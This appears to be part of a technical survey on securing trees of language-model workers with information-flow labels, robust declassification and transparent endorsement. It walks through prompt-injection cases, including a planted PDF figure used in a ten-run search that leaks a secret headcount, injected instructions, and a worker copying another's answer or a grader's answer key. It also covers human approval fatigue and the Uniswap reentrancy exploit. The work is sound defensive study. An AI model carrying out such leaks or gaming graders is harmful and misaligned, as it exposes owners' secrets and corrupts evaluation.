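| The parent, if a model | the subanswers, usually not the sources | the text of the subanswers | Only if it acts for the owner |
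| A separate checking model | whatever the designer supplies | the text it checks, faults it shares with the worker | Only if it acts for the owner |
| Fixed program code | the values its rule tests | whoever wrote or certified it, the tested values | Yes, if somebody other than its operator certified it |
| A human | what the interface displays | the display, workload, habit | Yes, if the person is the owner or acts for the owner |
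| Several jointly | everything its members have in view | anything that affects all the members | Yes, as A ∧ B |

The worker has the best evidence because it has read the source, but is also the most exposed to influence from whoever wrote the source. In LLMbda, the program-counter label stops W2 from endorsing its own figure. W2 can still help another certifier by returning the passage that contains the figure.

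If a parent is a model and decides whether to endorse a subanswer before reading it, as Randori's planner does, it cannot judge the content. If it reads the subanswer first, its context becomes untrusted, and under LLMbda's rule an endorsement that depends on that context has no effect.

Kolluri and colleagues avoid the problem in Prudentia, an agent they built on FIDES. Its planning model can request an endorsement when it opens a variable that holds untrusted data, but the user grants or refuses it. Prudentia has no such request for declassification. Users approve individual tool calls instead, because Kolluri and colleagues thought the right decision about private data depends heavily on the situation.

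A separate checking model has to read W2's figure, and probably the PDF, so under the label rule its verdict is also untrusted. A further model could check that verdict, but its own verdict would have the same label. The regress stops only when the owner delegates authority to a checker and accepts its verdict despite the label.

Instructions planted in the PDF have no effect on a fixed program that compares two numbers. Such a program fits Clark and Wilson's rules well, but it misses anything its rule doesn't cover. For instance, a check that revenue lies between $40 million and $60 million would accept figures that lead to opposite announcements. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a study of approval for agents' actions, an attacker who split a payment into small pieces succeeded every time when the policy set no limit on the total, and never when it set one.

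The data's owner, or someone who represents the owner, has the clearest right to certify a subanswer, but can judge only what the interface displays. In Prudentia, the label system determines when a call needs approval, so an attacker cannot suppress the request. Kolluri and colleagues leave to future work the problem of stopping an attacker from shaping the text that the person reads before deciding.

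Joint certification is stronger if the certifiers fail for different reasons. The firm might require both an automated check of the revenue figure against bank receipts and an accountant's approval. If either were enough (A ∨ B), an attacker would only need to get past the weaker one. Extra calls to one model add little, because if M is the principal for that model, M ∧ M is M. Repeated calls may catch random errors, but they are unlikely to catch a fault that every call shares.

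### How carefully people approve

Designers often send difficult cases to a human. Zhong and colleagues argue that constant requests tire users and make them more likely to approve a harmful action without thinking. Kolluri and colleagues make a similar argument and cite earlier research. Both claims are plausible, but neither team tested its claim on users.

Kolluri and colleagues measure how often a system would have to ask for approval by counting the tool calls in successful runs that the label checks cannot clear. They assume that a person would approve each one. They ran AgentDojo five times and averaged the totals. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked about every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals across the benchmark. Adding label checks reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8. With o4-mini, FIDES needed 36.8 approvals and Prudentia 19.2, and they completed similar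 shares of the tasks, 75.7% and 73.2%.

Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because it asks the user about data instead of actions. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email lists ten tasks. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten without asking again, but if the agent reads it without endorsement, it needs ten approvals. Endorsing a subanswer that many later steps use would save effort in the same way, though a mistake would spread further. The reported lack of successful attacks does not address this risk, because it partly depends on the assumption that a human reviewer would stop any malicious call.

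In their AgentDojo test, Zhong and colleagues skipped every call that would have needed confirmation. They measured needless confirmation requests on 37 cases of their own, in which an agent might leak private data. A system that asked about every call did so needlessly in 11 cases. RTBAS, which tries to identify the parts of the context that matter for each call, asked needlessly in three cases when a model identified those parts and in six when a small network trained on attention scores did. Both versions failed to ask in four cases where they should have.

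In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no professional software background each review a scripted agent's actions over a simulated day. Seven of the 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance, went beyond what the user had asked for.

Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the excessive ones. They spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, about eight seconds each. In another group, a model cleared eight actions and referred the other ten to the participants. Those ten included all seven excessive actions, but the participants approved 46.1% of the excessive ones. The remaining group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive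 actions that came back to them.

So fewer requests did not lead to more careful decisions here. But the study provides little evidence about fatigue, because the sessions were short and the three designs differed in several ways. Yan also assigned some later participants to the group with standing rules without randomising. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes, since a user may be glad of travel insurance they did not request.

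Evidence on fatigue itself is thinner. In *Options, Not Clicks*, a 2026 study of consent prompts, only three of 16 users reported reading the prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of 290 incident reports about agents and files. In 80 of these the system had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a proper decision. Incident reports can show how approval fails but not how often, because people seldom report approvals that went well. *Approve What, Exactly?* only assumes fatigue in its simulations, and its ranking of approval policies changed with the assumed values.

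A user who chooses "Always Allow" gives a standing endorsement. A system that learns from past clicks can create one by mistake. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. So a run of approved subanswers from one worker is a poor reason to let that worker act for the owner.

All of these studies concern actions. Reviewing a subanswer is probably harder, because a reviewer can understand a request to buy a $25 lounge pass from the request alone but has to check a revenue figure against its source. An organisation can at least measure how well its own reviewers do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. It also recommends giving them deliberately wrong proposals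 and blocking any they approve before harm results. In a reasoning tree, the firm could mix false revenue figures with real ones and count how many of the false ones its reviewers endorse.

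## Keeping untrusted workers out of the decision to release

Ownership rules determine who may relax a label, but someone without that authority can still influence how it is used. Askarov and Myers give the example of a service that holds old data and new data, with the new data under embargo until a set time. The service compares the time of each request with the embargo time to decide which data to return. Only the service can declassify the new data, but the requester supplies the request time, so anyone who enters a late enough time gets the new data early.

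Robust declassification requires that an attacker be unable to affect what a system releases or whether the release happens. Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced this condition in 2001 for an abstract model of system states, and Myers and colleagues restated it for a small programming language in 2006. In Zdancewic's summary, if a downgrade weakens a principal's restrictions, that principal must trust the decision to downgrade. The condition also applies to owners, who cannot authorize a release that an attacker has influenced. Chong and Myers consider this an advantage over access control. In work on language models, *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026) cites robust declassification for the distinction between low-trust influence and the authority to release.

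In the revenue tree, the firm owns the headcount and may publish an answer that depends on it. Whoever wrote W2's PDF has no authority over the headcount, but chooses the revenue figure R that goes into the comparison. The original papers are about ordinary programs, so applying their results to this tree extends them.

### Comparing attacks

Myers and colleagues write a program as trusted code with holes, c[•], and let the attacker fill the holes with code. The idea came from work on splitting one program across several machines, some of them untrusted. In a reasoning tree, the untrusted workers would fill the holes. In the basic definition, the attacker's code can read and write public, untrusted variables but cannot declassify anything, because an attacker who could declassify directly would not need to influence the trusted code.

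Take two starting memories, M₁ and M₂, that may hold different secrets, and two attacks, a and a′. The program is robust if, for every such choice,

⟨M₁, c[a]⟩ ≅ ⟨M₂, c[a]⟩ implies ⟨M₁, c[a′]⟩ ≈ ⟨M₂, c[a′]⟩

Here ≅ means that both runs finish and look the same to somebody who sees only public data, while ≈ means that they look the same if both finish. The condition means that if one attack cannot tell two secrets apart, no other attack can. The left side requires both runs to finish because an attack that makes the program loop forever reveals nothing, and if such attacks counted, hardly any program that releases information could satisfy the condition.

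The revenue tree fails this test. Suppose the headcount is 240 in M₁ and 260 in M₂. If the PDF gives revenue of $60 million, the ratio of revenue to headcount is above $200,000 in both cases, and the firm publishes "yes" both times. If the PDF's author changes the figure to $50 million, the firm publishes "yes" for 240 and "no" for 260, so the published answer now reveals which of the two headcounts is the real one.

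According to *Secure Typed Languages* (Meyers 2019, lecture notes that misspell Myers's name), one run can show that a program gave a wrong result, but showing a violation takes two runs for noninterference and four for robustness. A firm that wanted to test its tree for robustness would therefore have to run it on every combination of two ledgers and two versions of the PDF.

According to *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic*, any breach of confidentiality that an attacker can cause in a robust system must already exist when the attacker does nothing. The designer therefore only has to judge whether the system's ordinary releases are acceptable, and doesn't need to imagine every possible attack.

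### The typing rule

Testing every pair of secrets and every pair of attacks is impossible, so Myers and colleagues check the program's labels before it runs. Suppose the program declassifies an expression with label ℓ′ to a new label ℓ and stores the result in a variable v. The rule allows this if

- ℓ′ is trusted, so the attacker has not influenced the data
- the program-counter label pc is trusted, so the attacker has not influenced whether execution reached this point
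- ℓ has the same integrity as ℓ′, so the operation changes only confidentiality
- ℓ ⊔ pc may flow to the label of v.

They prove that every program that passes the full set of rules is robust. The trust conditions explain the verdicts on their example programs. In each example, the attacker's code runs first and z is a trusted secret unless otherwise noted in the table.

| What the trusted code does next | Verdict | Reason |
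|---|---|---|
| releases z | accepted | the attacker can change neither z nor the fact of its release |
| releases z if x is true, where x is trusted | accepted | the attacker cannot set x |
| releases z if x is true, where x is untrusted | rejected | the attacker sets x and so decides whether z comes out |
| copies one of two untrusted secrets into y, depending on an untrusted x, then releases y | rejected | the attacker picks which secret comes out |

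An earlier rule of Zdancewic's accepted the last program, because it checked only the program counter. The release happens unconditionally there, so pc is trusted, but the attacker has already decided what y contains. Researchers call this laundering: the attacker moves a secret into a place that the system is going to release from anyway. (A password checker has the same weakness if an attacker can store some other secret as the password and then guess at it.)

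At least one later system drops the condition on the data. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* permits some declassifications of untrusted secrets, and acknowledges that an attacker who may influence such a secret could affect how much the program reveals.

In a reasoning tree, the condition on the data matters most when the firm doesn't trust the worker that reads the secret source. W3 reads the whole ledger and returns one number. A faulty or hostile W3 could return the chief executive's salary, in thousands of dollars, instead of the headcount. The parent would divide by it as usual, and the published answer would reveal something about the salary. If the firm labels W3's subanswer secret and untrusted (S,U), the rule blocks the release until somebody endorses the number.

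The last condition in the rule prevents a different mistake. Suppose the firm publishes its answer only when the answer is "yes". Whether the program reaches the declassification then depends on the headcount, so pc is secret and v must be secret too. Without this condition, readers could infer from the firm's silence that the answer was "no".

Myers and colleagues also don't allow holes for the attacker's code in a branch that depends on a secret, because the attacker would learn the secret just from seeing the code run. Under this rule, the parent couldn't give an untrusted worker the fourth subquestion from the earlier example, which it sends only when the headcount is above 250.

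### Finding the headcount in ten runs

The parent publishes "yes" exactly when R/N is above $200,000, that is, when N is below R/200,000. The PDF's author chooses R, and so chooses the number that the firm compares with its headcount.

Suppose an outsider knows only that the headcount is between 1 and 1,024, and that the firm reruns the tree and publishes a new answer whenever the PDF changes. The outsider can plant figures that halve the remaining possibilities with each run. If the true headcount is 250 and the ledger doesn't change between runs, the search goes as follows.

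| Run | Planted revenue | "Yes" means N is below | Published answer | Headcounts still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $102.6 million | 513 | yes | 1–512 |
| 2 | $51.4 million | 257 | yes | 1–256 |
| 3 | $25.8 million | 129 | no | 129–256 |
| 4 | $38.6 million | 193 | no | 193–256 |
| 5 | $45.0 million | 225 | no | 225–256 |
| 6 | $48.2 million | 241 | no | 241–256 |
| 7 | $49.8 million | 249 | no | 249–256 |
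| 8 | $50.6 million | 253 | yes | 249–252 |
| 9 | $50.2 million | 251 | yes | 249–250 |
| 10 | $50.0 million | 250 | no | 250 |

Ten runs are enough for any headcount in the range, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Each run reveals only one yes-or-no answer, which the firm may have judged acceptable. It would have been acceptable if the revenue had been fixed at its true value of $50 million, because the answer would show only whether the headcount was below 250, and nine more runs would repeat it. The attack works because each new revenue figure makes the same release test the headcount against a different threshold.

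The typing rule stops the search at the first run. The answer is still (S,U) before release, and the rule forbids declassifying untrusted data, even though the firm owns the headcount and wants to publish.

### How much control the attacker has

Askarov and Myers study the same kind of leak in the one-line program `low := u < h`, where the attacker sets `u`, `h` is secret, and `low` is public. They describe what the attacker knows as the set of starting memories that fit everything made public so far, so a smaller set means the attacker has learned more. The last column of the table above is such a set.

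They also define attacker control, the set of attacks that would have had the same effect on knowledge. Suppose h is 7 and the attacker sets u to 5. The program publishes "true", and the attacker learns that h is more than 5. Any u below 7 would have produced "true", so attacker control after the release is the set of attacks that set u below 7. Just before the release, it also included attacks that set u to 7 or above, which would have produced "false". The release narrowed the set, so the program isn't robust by Askarov and Myers's definition, which allows a release to exclude only attacks that stop the program from reaching it.

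The embargo example fails for a different reason. The requester cannot alter the new data but can decide whether the service releases them, so under the typing rule the program counter is untrusted. In the one-line program low := u < h, the release always happens, but the attacker decides which fact about h it reveals, so the data are untrusted. The revenue tree is like the one-line program, with R/200,000 in place of u and the comparison reversed.

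When robustness is defined by attacker knowledge, the program `low := h; low′ := u < h` is, oddly, robust. It publishes the whole secret before using the attacker's value `u`, so the attacker can learn nothing more from the comparison. A typing rule depends only on labels, so it would still reject a declassification of the comparison. The rule accepts only robust programs, but it also rejects some robust ones.

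Askarov and Myers had a further reason for a new definition. Under the older one, a program that never finishes counts as robust whatever it publishes along the way, so the definition is useless for servers and would be useless for a reasoning tree that runs as a permanent service. Their stricter definition covers such programs, including cases where the attacker learns something because the program gets stuck. For example, it rejects a program that loops while u > h and then publishes a constant, because the attacker can infer that h is below u if the program gets stuck.

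### What endorsing the revenue figure excuses

The firm can satisfy the typing rule by endorsing R before the division. If the firm trusts its workers, the answer is then (S,T), and the parent may declassify it. But if nobody checks the figures, the outsider can still plant them and find the headcount in ten runs.

The program is no longer robust in the original sense, since the attacker still influences the release. Myers and colleagues therefore define a weaker property, qualified robustness, for programs that use endorsement. They intended it for cases where outsiders should have some influence. For example, a shop may sell either of two confidential reports and let the customer pick. In the game Battleship, each player hides ships on a grid and the opponent names a square to fire at. The program has to reveal whether that square holds a ship. Endorsing the opponent's move means accepting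 any square, as the rules of the game do.

The definition of robustness stays the same, but every endorsement now returns an arbitrary value instead of the real one. A program therefore has a set of possible runs, and two sets look the same if every run that finishes in one has a matching run in the other. In the revenue tree, the endorsed R could be any figure. For any two different headcounts, some value of R gives different answers, so the two sets of runs look different whatever the attacker does. The "if" part of the definition is therefore never true for two different headcounts, and the tree passes without any further test.

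So when the firm endorses R, it formally claims that its confidentiality policy doesn't depend on what R is, but an accountant who approves the figure is probably claiming that it is correct. The accountant's approval protects the headcount only if the check is good enough to stop the attacker from choosing the figure. If the accountant approves whatever arrives, the headcount still leaks, even though the tree has qualified robustness.

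The decision to endorse also needs protection. In another of Myers and colleagues' programs, an attacker-controlled variable decides whether to endorse a value, and that value then decides whether to release a secret. Their typing rule for endorsement rejects this program because it requires a trusted program counter. LLMbda similarly makes such an endorsement ineffective. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) adds a counterpart requirement, transparent endorsement, under which secrets must not influence endorsements either.

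Treating an endorsed value as arbitrary can also hide a leak that has nothing to do with the endorsement. Myers and colleagues show this with a program that does the following:

- It reduces an untrusted number to 0 or 1 and endorses the result.
- It releases a secret if the endorsed number is above 42.
- It releases the same secret if a second untrusted variable is true.

The release that depends on 42 can never happen when the program runs. But the definition lets the endorsed number be anything, so it counts that release as possible. Any two secrets then look different whatever the attacker does, and the program satisfies the definition even though the attacker controls the other release through the second variable. The typing rule, which is the check a designer would use, rejects the program, so the fault is in the definition.

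A guarantee about which runs are possible is also weak when a program runs many times. Meyers describes a program that publishes either a secret number from 0 to 100 or a random number from the same range. Any single output could have been random, but over many runs the secret number comes up more often than any other. Since models sample their replies, a reasoning tree could leak in the same way.

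Askarov and Myers's version records the real value at each endorsement instead of using arbitrary values, and it compares only attacks that produced the same endorsed values. It leaves out the others, which they call irrelevant attacks. With h at 7, the program low := endorse(u < h) now passes. An attack that sets u to 1 makes the program endorse "true", so attacks with u at 7 or above are irrelevant. All the remaining attacks lead to the same release.

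This makes it possible to see exactly which influence an endorsement excuses. Take a program that goes on to use u in a second comparison, with another secret h″:

low := endorse(u < h); low′ := u < h″

Askarov and Myers reject it. If h is 7 and h″ is 3, the values 1 and 5 for u both make the endorsed comparison true, but only 1 is below h″. Two attacks can therefore match on everything the program endorsed and still produce different releases. If the program endorses u itself, Askarov and Myers accept the second comparison, because attacks with the same u also give the same result for everything computed from it.

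The same difference affects where the firm should put its endorsement. If it endorses only the comparison of revenue with headcount, it cannot later publish whether revenue per customer rose, which it would compute from the same R and a secret number of customers. Endorsing R on arrival would let it publish both. That endorsement is also easier to check, but it allows R to influence every later release, so the check has to be good enough for all of them.

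### Several owners, several attackers

These definitions assume a single attacker, but in a real system, each party may regard the others as attackers. Chong and Myers illustrate this with a series of ten sealed-bid auctions between Alice and Bob. Alice might worry that Bob could get the program to reveal her bid before he bids, or to release her credit card number instead. Bob might have the same worries about Alice, and both might distrust the auctioneer.

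Chong and Myers use the readers and writers in the decentralized label model to require robustness from every principal's point of view. When a program changes a label from L_from to L_to, any principal p must believe that each principal q who gains read access, according to p, influenced neither the data nor the decision to release them.

A compiler cannot check this directly. It would have to prove that q is not among the writers, but it doesn't know every delegation of authority that will exist when the program runs. Chong and Myers use a stricter test that needs only partial knowledge. It turns the list of possible writers into a list of readers and requires

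L_from ⊑ L_to ⊔ writersToReaders(L_from)

together with the same condition for the writers of pc. Anyone who could have influenced the release, and who will be able to read the result, must already have had permission to read the original. They proved that the test enforces robustness against all attackers, and built it into Jif, an extension of Java with labels. For endorsement, the corresponding requirement is that if an endorsement removes somebody from the list of possible writers, that person must not have influenced the decision to endorse.

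If a payroll company owns a policy on the headcount, it must endorse R as well as agree to publication, unless the firm can act for it. Without that authority, the firm's endorsement doesn't count for the payroll company. From the payroll company's point of view, anyone could have influenced R, including people who will read the published answer, so the release is not robust. Before endorsing R, the payroll company would probably want to see how the firm had checked it.

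The condition stops people from using a release to learn secrets they aren't permitted to read, but it lets people who already have permission influence what others learn. If the PDF's author already had permission to read the headcount, the published answer would give them no new access, so the condition would allow them to choose R. Their choice would then determine what the public learns about the headcount.

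### Amount and timing

Robustness does not limit how much a system releases. A program that always publishes its whole secret is robust, because no attacker can change what comes out. A firm that published its headcount every year would be robust too, but the original revenue tree is not, even though it releases only one yes-or-no answer per run. Myers and colleagues do not present robustness as a complete test of whether a release is secure, and they list other methods that specify or measure what a program may reveal. A system needs both robustness and a limit of this kind, because an attacker can get around a limit of one answer per run, as the ten-run search shows, and robustness alone would allow the firm to publish the ledger.

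Myers and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot measure time. Suppose the parent sends a confidential follow-up subquestion whenever the ratio of revenue to headcount is within 1% of $200,000, and the firm publishes only a fixed notice that the tree has finished. The program can pass the typing rules because the notice's wording never changes. But an outsider who plants a revenue figure of $50 million and sees the notice arrive late can guess that the headcount is close to 250. They expected no major difficulty in extending their approach to timing, but left that for later work.

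More recent work has focused on programs that don't finish and on endorsement. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) notes that robust declassification cannot limit what an attacker learns from whether a program makes progress, and that enforcing it requires prohibiting endorsement. The revenue tree needs endorsement as long as its only revenue figure comes from an unsigned PDF.

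## Endorsing only what the worker could have read

Robust declassification keeps untrusted data from influencing the release of a secret, but data stop counting as untrusted once a program endorses them. The protection therefore depends on what the program may endorse, and earlier languages did not limit how secret endorsed data could be. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) adds a limit called transparent endorsement, under which a program may endorse data only if the data's author could have read them.

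A worker can sometimes write data it cannot read, which Cecchetti and colleagues call an "opaque write". In *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, Kanniwadi and Myers (2026) give the example of a Unix process that can blank out the first page of a file it has permission to write to but not to read. They call this kind of change "mauling". The idea comes from cryptography, where some encryption schemes let an attacker alter a hidden message in a predictable way without decrypting it.

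### The copied password

A password checker takes a guess from an untrusted user, endorses it, compares it with the stored password and declassifies the yes-or-no result. The stored password is secret and trusted (S,T). Suppose the designer labels the guess secret and untrusted (S,U), perhaps because a guess can be sensitive too.

Data labelled (S,T) may flow to (S,U), so faulty or hostile code that calls the checker can pass the stored password itself as the guess. The checker endorses this guess, compares the password with itself and lets the attacker in, even though the attacker never learns the password. The older rules allow this. Robust declassification is satisfied because both values in the comparison are trusted by the time the checker releases the result.

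The fix is to label the guess public and untrusted (P,U), where "public" means the guesser can read it. The stored password cannot flow into a public variable, so the attacker has to supply a guess they know. The more secret label was less secure, as Kanniwadi and Myers point out about a similar program.

### Alice's bid plus one

In the second example, Alice and Bob take part in a sealed-bid auction run by an auctioneer they both trust. Each bid has a label that lets Alice and Bob read it only if both agree. Alice submits her bid, and the auctioneer endorses it and sends it to both of them, still sealed. Bob then sets his own bid to Alice's bid plus one. He can't read the result, but it has the same secrecy label as Alice's bid, so the label system allows the assignment. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid and opens both, and Bob wins by $1.

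The designer repairs the auction by labeling each bid so that its own bidder can read it. Alice's bid can no longer flow into Bob's, because Bob may not read Alice's secrets. The auctioneer can still endorse both bids, since each bidder could read their own.

### The rule and its mirror image

Suppose a program endorses data from an old label ℓ′ to a new label ℓ. The typing rule keeps confidentiality the same and requires that pc, the program-counter label, may flow to ℓ. Its key premise is

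ℓ′← ⊑ ℓ← ⊔ ∇((ℓ′ ⊔ pc)→)

The arrows denote the integrity (←) and confidentiality (→) parts of a label, as in flow-limited authorization. The operator ∇, called "voice", turns a confidentiality level into the matching integrity level, so ∇(p→) is p←. Anyone who could have written the data must have enough authority to read them, unless the data already have the integrity that the endorsement would give. Because the formula includes pc, the same requirement applies to any secret that influenced whether the endorsement would happen.

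In the flawed auction, Bob's bid has integrity B← and confidentiality (A ∧ B)→. The right-hand side is (A ∧ B)← ⊔ (A ∧ B)←, which is (A ∧ B)←. The premise fails because data that Bob alone vouches for are less trusted than data that both vouch for. After the repair, Bob's bid has confidentiality B→, and the right-hand side becomes (A ∧ B)← ⊔ B←. A join takes the less trusted of the two, so the right-hand side is B← and the premise holds.

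The corresponding premise for declassification is

ℓ′→ ⊑ ℓ→ ⊔ Δ((ℓ′ ⊔ pc)←)

where Δ, called "view", turns an integrity level into the matching confidentiality level. It does the same job as Chong and Myers's test that turns writers into readers. Declassification thus requires a minimum of integrity, and endorsement allows a maximum of confidentiality.

The formal definition of transparent endorsement compares the same four runs as robust declassification, two secrets under two attacks, but swaps the roles of secrets and attacks. If two attacks have the same effect as each other on trusted data when the program holds one secret, they must also do so when it holds another. (Both definitions exclude some inputs as irrelevant.) Suppose one attack on the flawed password checker submits the word "apple" and the other submits a copy of the stored password. If the password is "apple", the checker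 endorses the same guess both times. If it is "pear", the guesses differ, and the checker accepts only the copy.

### What the combined condition guarantees

Robust declassification alone covers only programs that never endorse, and transparent endorsement alone covers only programs that never declassify. Cecchetti and colleagues combine them into nonmalleable information flow, which covers programs that do both. Untrusted data may influence a release only after it has been endorsed, and secret data may influence an endorsement only after it has been declassified. The definition therefore compares two attacks only as long as they have produced the same trusted values, much as Askarov and Myers compare only attacks that agree on what the program endorsed. Every program that passes the typing rules satisfies nonmalleable information flow.

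Kanniwadi and Myers object that the 2017 definition depends on how the programmer writes the code. If the flawed auction always returned 0, it would still violate the definition because its run contains the bad endorsement, even though nobody could gain from it. In their version, a program is secure if every attacker who can maul has an equivalent attacker who cannot. The auction that always returns 0 passes, but the original fails because no bid that Bob chooses on his own will always beat Alice's by exactly one.

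They also prove that any attack on a well-typed program is equivalent to one by a much weaker attacker, who can only choose values for the program to endorse and read values that it declassifies. A reviewer therefore needs to consider an attacker only at the downgrade points. The proof is machine-checked, but it covers only deterministic programs with fixed trust relationships and ignores differences in whether a program finishes. It doesn't cover a tree of models that sample their replies.

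The strongest consequence of the 2017 rules is a theorem that secret, untrusted data can never be downgraded. The program cannot endorse the data first, because their author may have been unable to read them, and it cannot declassify them first, because robust declassification requires trusted data. Earlier languages let a program relabel any data as public and trusted (P,T) if the program's control flow was public and trusted.

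In the revenue tree, the parent's answer about revenue per employee is (S,U), so under these rules the firm can't endorse it at the root and then publish it. Endorsing W2's revenue figure on arrival, while it is still (P,U), was already the better choice, and here it is also necessary. The parent's answer is then (S,T), and the firm may declassify it.

The theorem would restrict an agent much more if it did everything in one context. In the lattice that Costa and colleagues use for FIDES, data that is both untrusted and confidential is at the top. Once a model has read both an outsider's email and a private file, its output gets that label. Under nonmalleable rules, nothing it wrote afterwards could become trusted or public.

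### Copied subanswers and false agreement

No published work appears to apply transparent endorsement to model workers, so the following case extends the condition to a new setting. LLMbda, by Garby and colleagues, comes close, but its endorsement rule sets no condition on who could read the value, so it would accept both of the flawed endorsements above.

Suppose a parent asks two workers, A and B, to find the same revenue figure independently, and endorses the figure if they agree. To measure how good B is, a grader also compares B's replies with a reference key on questions with known answers. The parent's program fills in placeholders such as {A} and {key} when it assembles text, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues' method does for subquestions. A careless version might fill in placeholders in workers' replies too, so B could return a placeholder instead of a number.

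Say that A has answered $48 million and the key holds the true figure, $50 million.

| B's reply | After the program fills it in | Matches A? | Matches the key? | What the match is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | no | yes | B found the right figure |
| {A} | $48 million | yes | no | nothing, because B repeated A's mistake |
| {key} | $50 million | no | yes | nothing about B's ability |

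In the last two replies, as with the copied password, B supplies a value that it cannot read, and the program treats the value as B's own work.

Agreement between two workers is weaker evidence if one copied the other. Suppose each worker is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over four wrong figures. If the workers are independent, both give the right figure in 64% of cases and the same wrong figure in 1% (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 4), so an agreed figure is right about 98% of the time. If B copies A, the two always agree, and the agreed figure is right only 80% of the time. A person who approves the figure after seeing only the two matching numbers can't tell whether B copied A. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents with persistent memory, treats a user's confirmation of an exact value as an endorsement, and that confirmation also depends on what the user can see.

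The fix for the auction works here too. The designer labels A's answer readable by A, B's answer readable by B, and the key readable by neither. A filled-in copy of A's answer or of the key may not flow into B's reply. If the designer gave B's reply a more secret label to allow this flow, the endorsement would fail. Once both replies are in, the parent endorses and compares them.

B could also copy an answer it has read. In APPA, for example, Kravchenko and colleagues start each child branch with a copy of the parent's transcript, which might already contain A's answer. Transparent endorsement only helps if the labels bar B from reading that answer. The subanswers in the revenue tree are mostly public, so the rule would let a checking worker read one and repeat it. A designer who wants independent answers therefore has to keep them sealed until every worker has replied, even if they aren't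 otherwise confidential. Sealing prevents copying, but workers that call the same model can still make the same mistakes.

The order of steps matters when the grader uses the key. If its program endorses B's reply only when the reply matches the key, the endorsement depends on a secret, so pc is secret and the rule rejects the endorsement. The repaired password checker avoids this by endorsing the guess first, comparing it in a secret, trusted context and then declassifying the result. A grader can do the same with B's reply.

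### Useful subanswers that the rule blocks

Transparent endorsement would be too strict if it ruled out every subanswer that an untrusted worker draws from a secret document. The headcount that W3 returns after reading the private ledger seems to be such a subanswer. If the firm doesn't trust W3, the headcount is (S,U) under the four simple labels, and by the theorem nobody can ever downgrade it.

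But whether data is "secret" or "untrusted" depends on the attacker. If the attacker is W3, the ledger is not secret, because W3 has to read it. If the attacker is an outsider who cannot influence W3, the headcount is secret but trusted. Neither attacker could have written data they couldn't read. If labels name principals, the firm lists W3 as a permitted reader of the ledger, and the endorsement passes. Kanniwadi and Myers call a label "uncompromised" if everyone who can write the data can also read it.

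The endorsement fails when somebody else can influence the worker. Suppose one worker reads both the ledger and the unsigned PDF, and the PDF contains the instruction "add ten to the headcount". The PDF's author has then changed a number they cannot see, as Bob did with Alice's bid. The table applies the rule to five subanswers, assuming each worker may read its own sources.

| Subanswer | Who could influence it but not read it | May the firm endorse it? | Possible redesign |
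|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the public PDF | nobody | yes | none needed |
| Headcount from the ledger alone | nobody | yes | none needed |
| Ratio from a worker that reads both | the PDF's author | no | use one worker per source and let the parent's program divide |
| Summary of a confidential file that includes an outsider's email | the sender | no | summarise the email separately and endorse that summary before combining it with the rest |
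| Verdict from a checker that sees both the PDF and the secret key | the PDF's author | no | have the checker extract a figure without the key, then compare by program |

An agent system could test for this automatically. Kravchenko and colleagues already label data with its permitted readers and a level of trust. If the label also listed possible authors, the system could check whether every author is also a permitted reader. Combining sources shrinks the set of readers and enlarges the set of authors, so the more a worker reads, the less likely its subanswer is to pass.

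Splitting the sources works well for the ratio, because a program can do the division. It works less well if the task is to find contradictions between the email and the rest of the file, since some worker has to see both. The firm could endorse a summary of the email and give it to a trusted worker along with the file. This satisfies the rule, but an instruction that survives in the summary can still steer the worker. The rule doesn't establish that the email's author is honest, so the content still needs to be checked. The firm's other options are to show the file to the email's sender, which it will seldom want to do, or to keep the result secret and untrusted and use it only as a draft.

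Cecchetti and colleagues built their rules into Flame, a Haskell library, and used it to adapt a small web application for shared memos. The application's password check passes the rules because the client can read the guess that the server endorses. This shows that programmers can work with the restriction, at least in a small program, but it gives little evidence of how many useful subanswers the restriction would block in a large tree.

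### When a worker calls back too early

Endorsement can also fail when no secrets are involved. *Mechanisms for Provable Integrity Protection in Decentralized Systems* (Cecchetti, 2021) describes two ways endorsement lets attackers violate a program's hidden assumptions. In one, a program endorses data that the data's author could not read. The other is reentrancy, in which trusted code calls untrusted code, which then calls back into trusted code before the original call has finished.

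A public service has to endorse control flow as well as data, because it lets untrusted users start trusted procedures. It usually relies on each request finishing before the same user can make another. If a procedure calls outside code halfway through, the user may be able to make a new request while the service's records are half updated.

*Compositional Security for Reentrant Applications* (Cecchetti, Yao and colleagues, 2021) explains how this happened to Uniswap, an exchange for digital tokens. Uniswap sets its prices to keep the product of its holdings of two tokens, X and Y, constant. If it holds 6 of each, the product is 36.

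1. The attacker sells 6 X. Uniswap works out that it should keep 3 Y and pay the attacker 3.
2. The X token moves the 6 X to Uniswap and notifies the attacker, before Uniswap has paid out any Y.
3. The attacker uses this moment to sell another 6 X. Uniswap now holds 12 X and still has 6 Y, so it calculates a product of 72 and pays 2 Y.
4. The first sale resumes and pays its 3 Y.

The attacker has received 5 Y for 12 X, while two separate sales would have paid only 4 Y. An audit found the flaw in January 2019, and thieves used it to take $25 million worth of tokens in April 2020. Each program followed the standard advice for avoiding reentrancy and looked secure on its own.

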